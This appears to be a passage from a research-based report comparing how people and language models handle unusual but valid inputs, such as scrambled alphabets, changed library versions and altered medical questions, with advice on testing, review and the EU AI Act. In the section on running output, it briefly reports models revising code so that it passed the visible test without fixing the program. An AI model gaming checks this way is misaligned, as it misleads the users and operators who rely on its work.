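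The car-wash question shows why human performance needs checking. Wunderlich had the survey company Rapidata ask 10,000 people to choose "drive" or "walk", and only 71.5% correctly chose "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better over ten runs. Some people probably clicked without reading, but random clicking could explain all the wrong answers only if 57% of respondents clicked randomly. The CORE-100 raters did much better, but only on questions they mostly agreed about.

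### Misleading names in code

Avidan and Feitelson gave people functions to read, either as the original developers wrote them or with the variables renamed to letters like `a`, `b` and `c`. According to *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021), reading times for three of the functions did not differ significantly between the versions. Several participants made mistakes, all on the versions with the original names, although the developers presumably hadn't meant those names to mislead anyone.

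Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in models. According to a theory by Brooks, summarised in *How Developers Choose Names* (2021), programmers use names to form hypotheses about what code does. This may be one reason for the human errors, since a misleading name would suggest a wrong hypothesis, and a reader who didn't check it carefully enough would keep it.

The experiment suggests that people can usually read such code but don't always notice when a name is wrong. A swap statement is easier to notice because the line itself is odd. That advantage would shrink in a long file, where the statement might be hundreds of lines from the code it affects.

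### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, `a b c d` changes to `a b c e`, and the solver has to change `i j k l` in the same way. Most people answer `i j k m`. To make the problem unusual, researchers supply a scrambled alphabet, such as one that begins `x y l k w b f z t n j r q`. In this alphabet, `x y l k` changes to `x y l w`, and `t n j r` should become `t n j q`. A solver who mistakenly used the ordinary alphabet would write `t n j s`.

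Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave such problems to 121 students and to GPT-3. The students' accuracy stayed high, but GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of problem when the rule also skipped a letter. It did much better at sorting letters and removing duplicates, where the answer contains only letters already in the question.

People in another study found the same problems harder. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, tested 99 people on rules that moved one place along the scrambled alphabet and 97 on rules that moved two. The second group was clearly less accurate, at 51.5%. Preparation may explain the difference between the studies. Hodel and West's students saw an example in the scrambled alphabet and answered 18 problems each, while Webb and colleagues' participants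 saw an example that didn't use that alphabet and answered six.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), a larger study, tested 263 people on problems that used alphabets with up to 20 letters moved, or with symbols in place of letters. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% and GPT-4 averaged 45%. The models' accuracy fell as the alphabet became stranger, while people's accuracy hardly changed. But people averaged only 36% on problems with one added complication, such as a reversed string, and 26% on problems with three.

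An unfamiliar layout can cause trouble for models even when the symbols are familiar. Lewis and Mitchell also tested people and models on grids of digits with one entry missing. Replacing the digits with symbols barely affected either group. Moving the gap from its usual place in the bottom-right corner cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 48%, while people scored 72% on the original grids and 77% on the altered ones.

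Children can also apply a rule to new symbols. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) compared 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on simple analogies in three alphabets, the last of which is an invented list of keyboard symbols.

| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
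|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The children got about a third of the problems wrong, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between alphabets. GPT-4o scored much higher than the children in the Latin alphabet but lower on the symbols. Claude 3.5 could identify which symbol came before or after another in the list, so its difficulty was at least partly in applying that order within an analogy. However, the models were limited to ten tokens per answer, which left no room for written reasoning.

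These studies show that people can solve simple analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet, but they don't show that people do so without effort. None reports times for individual problems, though Lewis and Mitchell expected 14 problems to take 20 to 30 minutes, or up to about two minutes each. The studies also can't show whether people would notice a changed alphabet on their own, because the instructions pointed it out.

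Some newer models now do better than people on these problems. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, ran Webb and colleagues' test on five of them:

| Model | Rule moves one place (%) | Rule moves two places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
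| Qwen3.8 27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

Four of the five models beat the earlier human score of 51.5% on the harder version. Long and colleagues didn't test the models on the ordinary alphabet, so their results don't measure how much the scrambling lowered each model's accuracy. The problems had also been public for some time, so the models may have trained on them.

### Logic that conflicts with belief

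People have more trouble when a logical conclusion contradicts what they believe. In *When fast logic meets slow belief*, Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016) measured accuracy, time and confidence in two experiments, with 45 and 84 students. One argument was valid despite its odd premise: if a child is happy, then it cries; suppose a child is happy; does it follow that the child cries?

This form of argument is called modus ponens. Modus tollens works backwards, from the child not crying to the conclusion that it isn't happy. The second experiment used syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two statements about categories, such as "all drinks are dralys". In each pair of figures below, the first is for arguments where logic and belief agree, and the second is for arguments where they conflict.

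| Argument | Correct (%) | Response time (seconds) | Confidence (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 97 / 73 | 4.2 / 4.5 | 2.59 / 2.35 |
| Modus tollens | 86 / 69 | 4.7 / 4.9 | 2.34 / 2.21 |
| Simple syllogisms | 90 / 72 | 9.1 / 10.3 | 2.60 / 2.54 |
| Complex syllogisms | 71 / 50 | 11.7 / 12.0 | 2.40 / 2.32 |

When a conclusion's validity conflicted with its believability, the students' accuracy fell 24 points on modus ponens, one of the simplest rules in logic, and dropped to chance on complex syllogisms. Some of these errors may come from the format. Half the trials asked whether the conclusion was believable instead of whether it was valid, so students may sometimes have answered the wrong question.

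People did well on an even simpler task without this switching. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues asked people and models to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". Both usually answered correctly that seas would then be smaller than puddles, and belief had no significant effect on accuracy. This task is perhaps the closest match to a redefined symbol, because the prompt states an unusual fact and the solver has to use it once. On syllogisms, however, both people and models tended to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion was believable. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), other researchers have since found similar effects in models across various rules of logic.

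The Wason selection task is hard for people even though it is short and has a definite answer. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 3 could. People often choose D and 3.

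Lampinen and colleagues found that people did no better than chance overall, and that larger models generally did better. The slowest 15% of people, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules, such as a minimum drinking age, but not on arbitrary ones. In the English part of *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, people scored 19% on a modified version of the task, while ChatGPT scored 85%, Claude 98% and Gemini 100%. The task is famous, so models have probably trained on many explanations of it.

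People can follow a simple argument to a conclusion they don't believe, but it takes them longer and they make more mistakes. There is some evidence that they notice the conflict. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, found that people were less confident when they gave an intuitive answer that was wrong. However, that study used probability problems. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* questions whether slower or less confident answers show that people have detected a clash with logic, at least when an argument is invalid. The drops in confidence that Trippas and colleagues measured were also small.

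### From failure to lack of understanding

Miceli-Barone and colleagues concluded from the builtin swap that language models lack deep understanding. Put in full, the argument has two premises:

1. Anyone who understands a rule applies it correctly, whatever symbols or subject matter it involves.
2. Language models stop applying rules correctly when the symbols or subject matter change.

If understanding a rule requires applying it correctly to unfamiliar inputs, and models fail to do this, then models don't understand the rule. The usual objection to the first premise is that people would fail the same standard. For example, students who got modus ponens wrong when it led to a strange conclusion presumably still understood the word "if".

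Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, extend this objection to everyday reasoning. They gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with two possible completions. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. The painting is still north, but people scored only 58% on compass-direction questions about nearby objects and 64% on those about distant objects, such as a city.

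People averaged 71% across all the scenarios, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. When a second group saw questions again, people tended to repeat their mistakes, and some wrote justifications for them, so the errors were not just lapses of attention. The kinds of question that people found hard were also hard for many of the models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning.

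Some of the human errors may reflect a different reading of the question. Fewer than 1% of people said that a stew on the table gets colder when Ali turns on the stove, although 79% said so about coffee. Careless guessing would have given about 50%, so nearly everyone must have assumed that the stove was heating the stew, perhaps because they saw no other reason to mention it. People who guessed at the writer's meaning in this way didn't necessarily fail to apply what they know about heat.

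The researchers also looked inside Gemma 4 12B, an open model whose answers were among the closest to people's. Some of its attention heads responded mainly to incidental details, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain. Disabling these heads made the model's answers much less like people's, while disabling heads that responded to the abstract relation had less effect. The experiment provides causal evidence about the model, but it supports the claim about people only by analogy.

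A weaker first premise would be that anyone who understands a rule can apply it to new symbols, given time, and can recognise a mistake. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can do this, since someone who misplaces the painting can step back and see the error. But under this premise, a quick forced answer is poor evidence against a model as well as a person, because it may measure habit more than ability.

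The format of the prompt mattered a lot for early models. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, GPT-3 answered trick questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. Telling it to use algebra cut the tempting answers from 80% to 29%, but correct answers rose only from 5% to 28% because many of the new answers were wrong in other ways. Later reasoning models could both avoid the habitual answer and work out the correct one, at least on the builtin swap.

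Tools make the argument harder to settle. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on the scrambled alphabet once it could run code, which it mainly used to find each letter's position. They conclude that GPT-4 had trouble with counting, not analogy. But the version with code also let GPT-4 write out its reasoning, while the version without code asked for only the answer, so either change could have helped. They acknowledge that people don't need to write code to count letters. Similarly, the agents that wrote Brainfuck through Python showed they could choose a good tool, but that may not be the ability the test was meant to measure.

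Defenders of the original argument can reply that people make fewer errors than models, or different kinds of errors. Results from 2023 and 2024 did show people making fewer. Children's scores held steady across alphabets while every model's fell, and models got every builtin swap wrong, which seems unlikely for programmers. But error counts no longer support a claim about language models in general, because GPT-5.4 made far fewer errors on the scrambled alphabet than people had. If more errors meant less understanding, people would now understand less than GPT-5.4.

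The evidence is mixed on whether models and people make the same kinds of errors. ChatGPT could explain the swap and then fail to apply it, but people also fail to apply rules they know. Studdiford and Lupyan cite earlier work in which people who could say how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for odd. On the Wason task, people tended to choose the two cards named in the rule, while models more often chose a card that the rule didn't cover. This difference is not robust, because the models' errors looked more like people's under a different scoring method.

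Hodel and West doubt that comparing models with people can show whether models can reason. They point out that adults would probably beat children on these analogies, but nobody would then conclude that children can't reason. They also argue that a test designed for people may not measure the same ability in a model.

The most useful missing evidence on the builtin swap is a score for programmers. Researchers could give programmers and current models the same functions with and without the swap, vary the time allowed, and ask afterwards whether anything looked unusual. Programmers might do as well with the swap as without it, as people did with simple analogies in new alphabets, or they might lose 20 points or more, as the students did when logic conflicted with belief.

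## What this means for deployment

A system can handle unusual inputs badly and still have an excellent average score. Suppose 0.5% of the requests that a system receives are unusual but valid, and it gets 60% of them wrong. It gets 2% of all other requests wrong. Its overall accuracy is

$$1 - (0.005 \times 0.60 + 0.995 \times 0.02) \approx 0.977$$

or 97.7%. If it handled unusual requests as well as ordinary ones, its accuracy would be 98%, so the whole problem lowers the score by only 0.3 percentage points. A test on 1,000 random requests would probably miss this, because it would contain about five unusual requests and have a margin of error of about 0.9 points.

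At 100,000 requests a day, however, 500 are unusual and the system gets 300 of them wrong. These errors fall unevenly on users. A company that relies on an old version of a library, or on its own configuration language, may send unusual requests all day. If ten such companies send 50 of these requests each, each company gets about 30 wrong answers a day, compared with one for a company that sends 50 ordinary requests.

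These figures are illustrative, and an operator would have to measure the rates for its own service. Estimating a failure rate of 60% to within ten points would take about 90 unusual requests. Finding that many by random sampling would mean drawing about 18,000 requests, so searching where unusual requests tend to arise is much less work.

### Libraries that change between versions

Most programs use libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. Their developers rename functions and change their inputs between versions, while large projects often stay on an old version for years. Code that matches most of the training data can therefore be wrong for a particular project.

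Version 0.13.0 of Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, replaced a setting called `bw` with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. When Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to write code for that version, it used `bw`. Their benchmark, *GitChameleon 2.0*, has 328 problems of this kind from 26 libraries and runs each answer against tests. The leading models they tested solved 48% to 51% of the problems.

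Newer models still do worse on functions that have changed. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tracked the functions of the scientific Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy through 29 versions. The table compares scores on functions that stayed the same throughout with scores on functions that developers added, removed or altered. The scores are averages over several tasks, such as completing a line of code and recalling a function's inputs.

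| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

Scores on changed functions fell steadily as versions got newer, while scores on unchanged functions stayed flat. A general difference in difficulty would not produce that pattern, although changed functions may also be harder because recently added ones have had less time to appear in public code.

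Naming the version in the prompt changed the models' answers but did not make them more accurate. Unlike a swap statement, a version number only indicates which facts to recall, and the model may never have learned them separately for each version. The main tests did not let models reason. When Cipollone and colleagues let three models reason about PyTorch, the models' scores rose, but the gap in scores between changed and unchanged functions still widened with newer versions.

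Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, put the missing facts in the prompt. They collected 270 library changes made after the models were trained and asked 11 models for code that used them. When the prompt had only a short note about the change, about 75% of the programs adopted it at least partly, and 43% of those ran. With full documentation, 66% of the programs that adopted the change ran. The models were small or are now old, so current ones should do better.

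The familiar-answer error explains only some of these failures. Among the programs that didn't adopt the change, 16% used the old function and 42% left out the relevant function.

### In-house languages and configuration files

Sharma and colleagues point out that companies often need models to work with internal languages, private configuration files and local tools that are absent from public code. Because they rarely publish this material, the closest evidence comes from public languages with a narrow purpose.

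*Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) tests 240 scripts that eight models wrote for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms and molecules. An automatic check found 46% of the newer models' scripts correct, though experts had not yet confirmed this result. Most of the faulty scripts contained only a few errors, so they could still save an expert some time, but they would be risky for a user who couldn't find those errors.

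*DSL-Bench* (2026) compares several specialised languages and finds that models write code with correct syntax much more often than code that does the task. Scores also vary more between languages than between models. A model's score on Python, or even on another specialised language, is therefore a poor guide to how well it will handle a company's own language.

An in-house format that resembles a common one may be especially risky, just as swapped operators did more damage than unknown signs. Suppose a company's configuration files look like a standard format, but `timeout: 30` means 30 minutes, not seconds. A model that assumes seconds will write a valid file that makes the system wait 60 times too long. A short guide to the format can help a lot, as one did for Cangjie, and it seems sensible to start the guide with the differences from the common format.

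### Medical questions where the usual answer is wrong

Several studies test whether models notice that the usual answer to a medical question no longer applies. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in 100 multiple-choice exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions with step-by-step reasoning.

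All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, although the article's text and table differ on which model lost how much. The two reasoning models lost the least, which fits the results for redefined symbols.

The altered question is harder than the original, so Bedi and colleagues are too strict when they argue that a model that truly reasoned would score the same on both versions. A test-taker can choose the best of four treatments just by ranking them, but choosing "none" requires confidence that every other treatment is wrong. Doctors might lose points too, but the study didn't test any.

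A much larger repetition found the same pattern in newer models. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option with "none of the above" in 2,382 questions and tested 23 model configurations without written reasoning. Accuracy fell for 21 of them. Gemma 4 31B dropped from 82% to 66% and Qwen3.8 27B from 79% to 68%. Even on questions they had originally answered correctly, Gemma chose "none of the above" only 71% of the time and Qwen only 73%. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also reports substantial drops in accuracy when no option is correct.

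Changing the patient's findings is closer to clinical practice than changing the answer options. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases. In each pair, the second case replaces the key findings of the first so that a different diagnosis is correct. The last column of the table covers only pairs in which the model diagnosed the first case correctly.

| Model | Original case correct (%) | Both cases correct (%) | Kept the original diagnosis (%) |
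|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 15.8 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 11.0 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2 | 11.3 | 46.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 12.4 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 40.3 | 11.9 | 43.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models have stronger priors, which make them more likely to miss contrary evidence. The last column gives this some support. But GPT-5 also diagnosed both cases correctly more often than any other model in the table, so choosing a weaker model to avoid the problem would be a mistake.

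These cases are also difficult. Chen and colleagues picked patients for whom two diseases were almost equally probable, and the models got about half of the original cases wrong. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and approved 96% of them, but the paper doesn't report how often physicians would diagnose the cases correctly.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) compared models with doctors on 100 questions written so that a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. In one, the patient takes a blood thinner, which usually raises concern about bleeding in the brain, but this patient was born without a brain. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap may well have closed since.

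### Building tests from real inputs

An operator can measure the problem by taking real requests and changing one fact in each so that the right answer changes too. For a coding assistant, the operator could keep the task but change the library version to one in which the function has a different name. For a medical system, the operator could replace the finding that separates two diseases. The operator should then score the model's answers to both versions of each request, as in CORE-100.

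Test pairs need careful editing. In an audit of 100 pairs from the larger test in *The Model Says Walk*, only four met the standard that the researchers later set for a minimal change. The two versions in a pair differed in length by about ten words on average, so something other than the deciding fact could have changed the model's answer. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether each edit is small enough and reverses the correct answer. Leaving that judgment to a language model would risk building the model's biases into the test.

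A few hundred pairs would be enough to show whether a system has a serious problem with a known kind of unusual input, but they can't reveal kinds that nobody thought to include. Complaints, corrections and logs of failed runs are better for finding those, particularly if the operator sorts these records by customer.

### Running the output

When the output is code, running it is the most effective check. Misra and colleagues let models revise their programs after seeing the error from one test, then scored the programs on separate hidden tests. GPT-4.1's score rose from 48.5% to 63.4%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 48.8% to 65.9%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 44.2% to 68.0%. Giving GPT-4.1 relevant documentation instead raised its score to 58.5%. Letting simple web-search agents run code also improved results in eight of nine combinations of model and search tool.

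The models improved even more on the test they could see, so some of the revisions fixed that test without fixing the program. A check can only expose mistakes that it triggers. Unlike a mishandled swap of `len` and `print`, many mistakes with library versions don't cause an error. Cipollone and colleagues found that models often fall back on familiar functions that exist in nearly every version, so the code runs but may not do what the project needs.

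The same limit applies to specialised languages. A LAMMPS script can run to the end but simulate the wrong physical system. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* relied on experts to judge the older models' scripts, because scripts can be right or wrong in too many ways for automatic checks to identify reliably.

An operator who can't run the output can ask the model to check its own work. Ashik and colleagues told models to verify that their code no longer used the old function and had no invented inputs, and to rewrite it if it failed either check. These prompts, combined with step-by-step reasoning, raised the share of programs that ran by about 11 points. The gain is useful and takes little effort, but the operator must already know what has changed.

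Checking against evidence also helps with diagnoses, though less. Chen and colleagues built an agent around Qwen3 32B that lists the patient's findings, looks up what would separate the candidate diseases, and penalises a diagnosis whose expected signs are missing. It kept the original diagnosis in 34% of the relevant pairs, compared with 43% for the model alone. However, the agent had also learned from thousands of training pairs built in the same way as the test, so it would probably help less with other kinds of case. When several copies of the same model debated the diagnosis, the share of pairs with both cases correct fell from 11.9% to 10.3%.

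### Flagging unusual requests

An operator could try to detect unusual requests before the model answers, for example by flagging text that a language model rates as improbable. An average over the whole text can hide a single strange line, so checking for the least probable short passage should work better. However, this would also flag rare names, typing errors and random identifiers.

Because unusual requests are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose it flags 80% of unusual requests and 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 requests a day, it flags 400 of the 500 unusual requests and 4,975 of the 99,500 ordinary ones. If it flags wrong answers as often as right ones within each group, the flagged requests include about 240 of the 300 errors on unusual inputs and 100 of the 1,990 errors on ordinary ones. A reviewer would find about one error in every 16 flagged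 requests, nearly three times the rate in a random selection, but would have to read 5,375 requests a day to find them all.

For known kinds of unusual input, simple rules are cheaper and more accurate. Code checkers can already warn when a program redefines a builtin, and a project's dependency list shows which library versions it uses. In contracts, a simple search could find the defined terms. The system can then put the relevant definition or documentation next to the request.

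Operators can also use the fact that these errors cluster. In the example at the start of this section, ten companies sent all 500 unusual requests. An operator that noticed their high failure rate could review everything they sent and find 300 errors in 500 requests.

### Confidence and disagreement

Flagging would be easier if models were less sure of themselves when they made these mistakes. One way to measure this is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers differ. The log-odds $\Delta$ between the familiar answer and the correct one show when this should work. If a model chooses only between these two, and each answer is an independent draw, the chance that five answers all give the familiar one is

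$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}\right)^5$$

| Log-odds of the familiar answer | Chance of giving it once (%) | Chance of giving it five times out of five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 21 |
| 3 | 95 | 78 |
| 6 | 99.8 | 99 |

Repeated sampling therefore catches errors only when the prior slightly outweighs the unusual fact. It would have missed the error in the many models that chose walking in all ten of Wunderlich's repeat runs.

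The most direct medical evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who asked models each question 15 times, varying the patient's age by a few days. The answers agreed with one another far more often than the models' accuracy justified. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones but still overconfident.

Kim and colleagues looked more closely at 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was right at least 11 times out of 15 on nine of them, wrong at least 11 times on eight, and mixed on three. An operator who flagged only the mixed results would have missed the eight questions the model usually got wrong. Comparing the answers might catch a few of those, since a model that is usually wrong may still choose different wrong options.

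A model's own probabilities give some indication of whether its answers are correct, but they can be badly wrong. Du and colleagues tested Jev, a model that scores a list of options instead of writing text, on 8,742 medical decisions. One version gave 1,819 of its choices a probability of 1, and 102 of those were wrong. About 80% of the choices with a probability of at least 0.9 were correct.

Scoring each option separately, as a yes-or-no question, worked better for Jev. With the same threshold, 90% to 97% of the choices it kept were correct, though it kept only about a fifth to a quarter of all decisions. Most of the choices it kept came from two datasets that were easy for Jev. The same change made another model, D3-27B, less accurate among its most confident choices, so operators would have to test the method on their own models. These figures cover ordinary questions, so they don't show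 how confident the models were when the right answer was "none of the above".

Letting models abstain didn't help much. Du and colleagues added an "abstain" option to questions that still had a correct answer. Jev abstained on about 4% of them, and its accuracy on the rest rose by at most half a point. D3-27B abstained on 3%, and its accuracy on the rest fell slightly.

A model's written explanation may not reveal its error to the user. Chen and colleagues report that in over 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning completely ignored the deciding symptom. A doctor who read only the explanation would see a coherent case for the wrong disease. Coding agents have a similar problem. Cipollone and colleagues argue that an agent looks up documentation when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, so it has no reason to check a familiar function that still runs.

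Low confidence is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but high-confidence answers still need checking. There is less evidence for the newest models. Reasoning training has made many of these errors less frequent, and nobody appears to have measured whether the remaining errors come with lower confidence.

### Sending cases to a person

Bedi and colleagues recommend limiting medical models to a supporting role under human oversight until the models perform consistently on unfamiliar cases. Oversight takes more staff time when flags are imprecise. At two minutes per request, reviewing the 5,375 requests flagged in the earlier example would take about 180 hours a day, the work of 22 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the 500 requests from the ten affected companies would take about 17 hours.

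An operator can also reduce the amount of review by considering how much harm a mistake would do. A setting in a test program may need no review if a wrong value would crash the program, but a silent change to a drug dose or a payment needs review even if an error is unlikely.

Reviewers make mistakes on the same inputs, as the physicians in Kim and colleagues' study did. Someone who checks hundreds of mostly correct answers may also stop noticing the exceptions. Showing the reviewer why the system flagged a case should help. For example, the system could highlight the line that redefines a function or the finding that doesn't fit the diagnosis. Asking for the reviewer's own answer before showing the model's could also help, because seeing a fluent wrong answer first might lead the reviewer to make the same mistake.

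### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices are classed as high-risk. An ordinary coding assistant would usually not be.

The article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from their surroundings or from interaction with people and other systems. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. It also covers security, which matters here because someone who knows which kinds of input are unfamiliar to a model can use them deliberately.

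Article 15 sets no minimum score and doesn't explicitly mention unusual but valid inputs. Providers have to state their system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. A provider could truthfully report 97.7% accuracy for the system in the opening example, but the ten companies with a 60% failure rate would learn almost nothing from that figure. A separate score for each known kind of unusual input would serve the article's purpose much better.

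The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, with an extra year for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for regulated products. Providers should check the current consolidated text of the Act for the date that applies to them.
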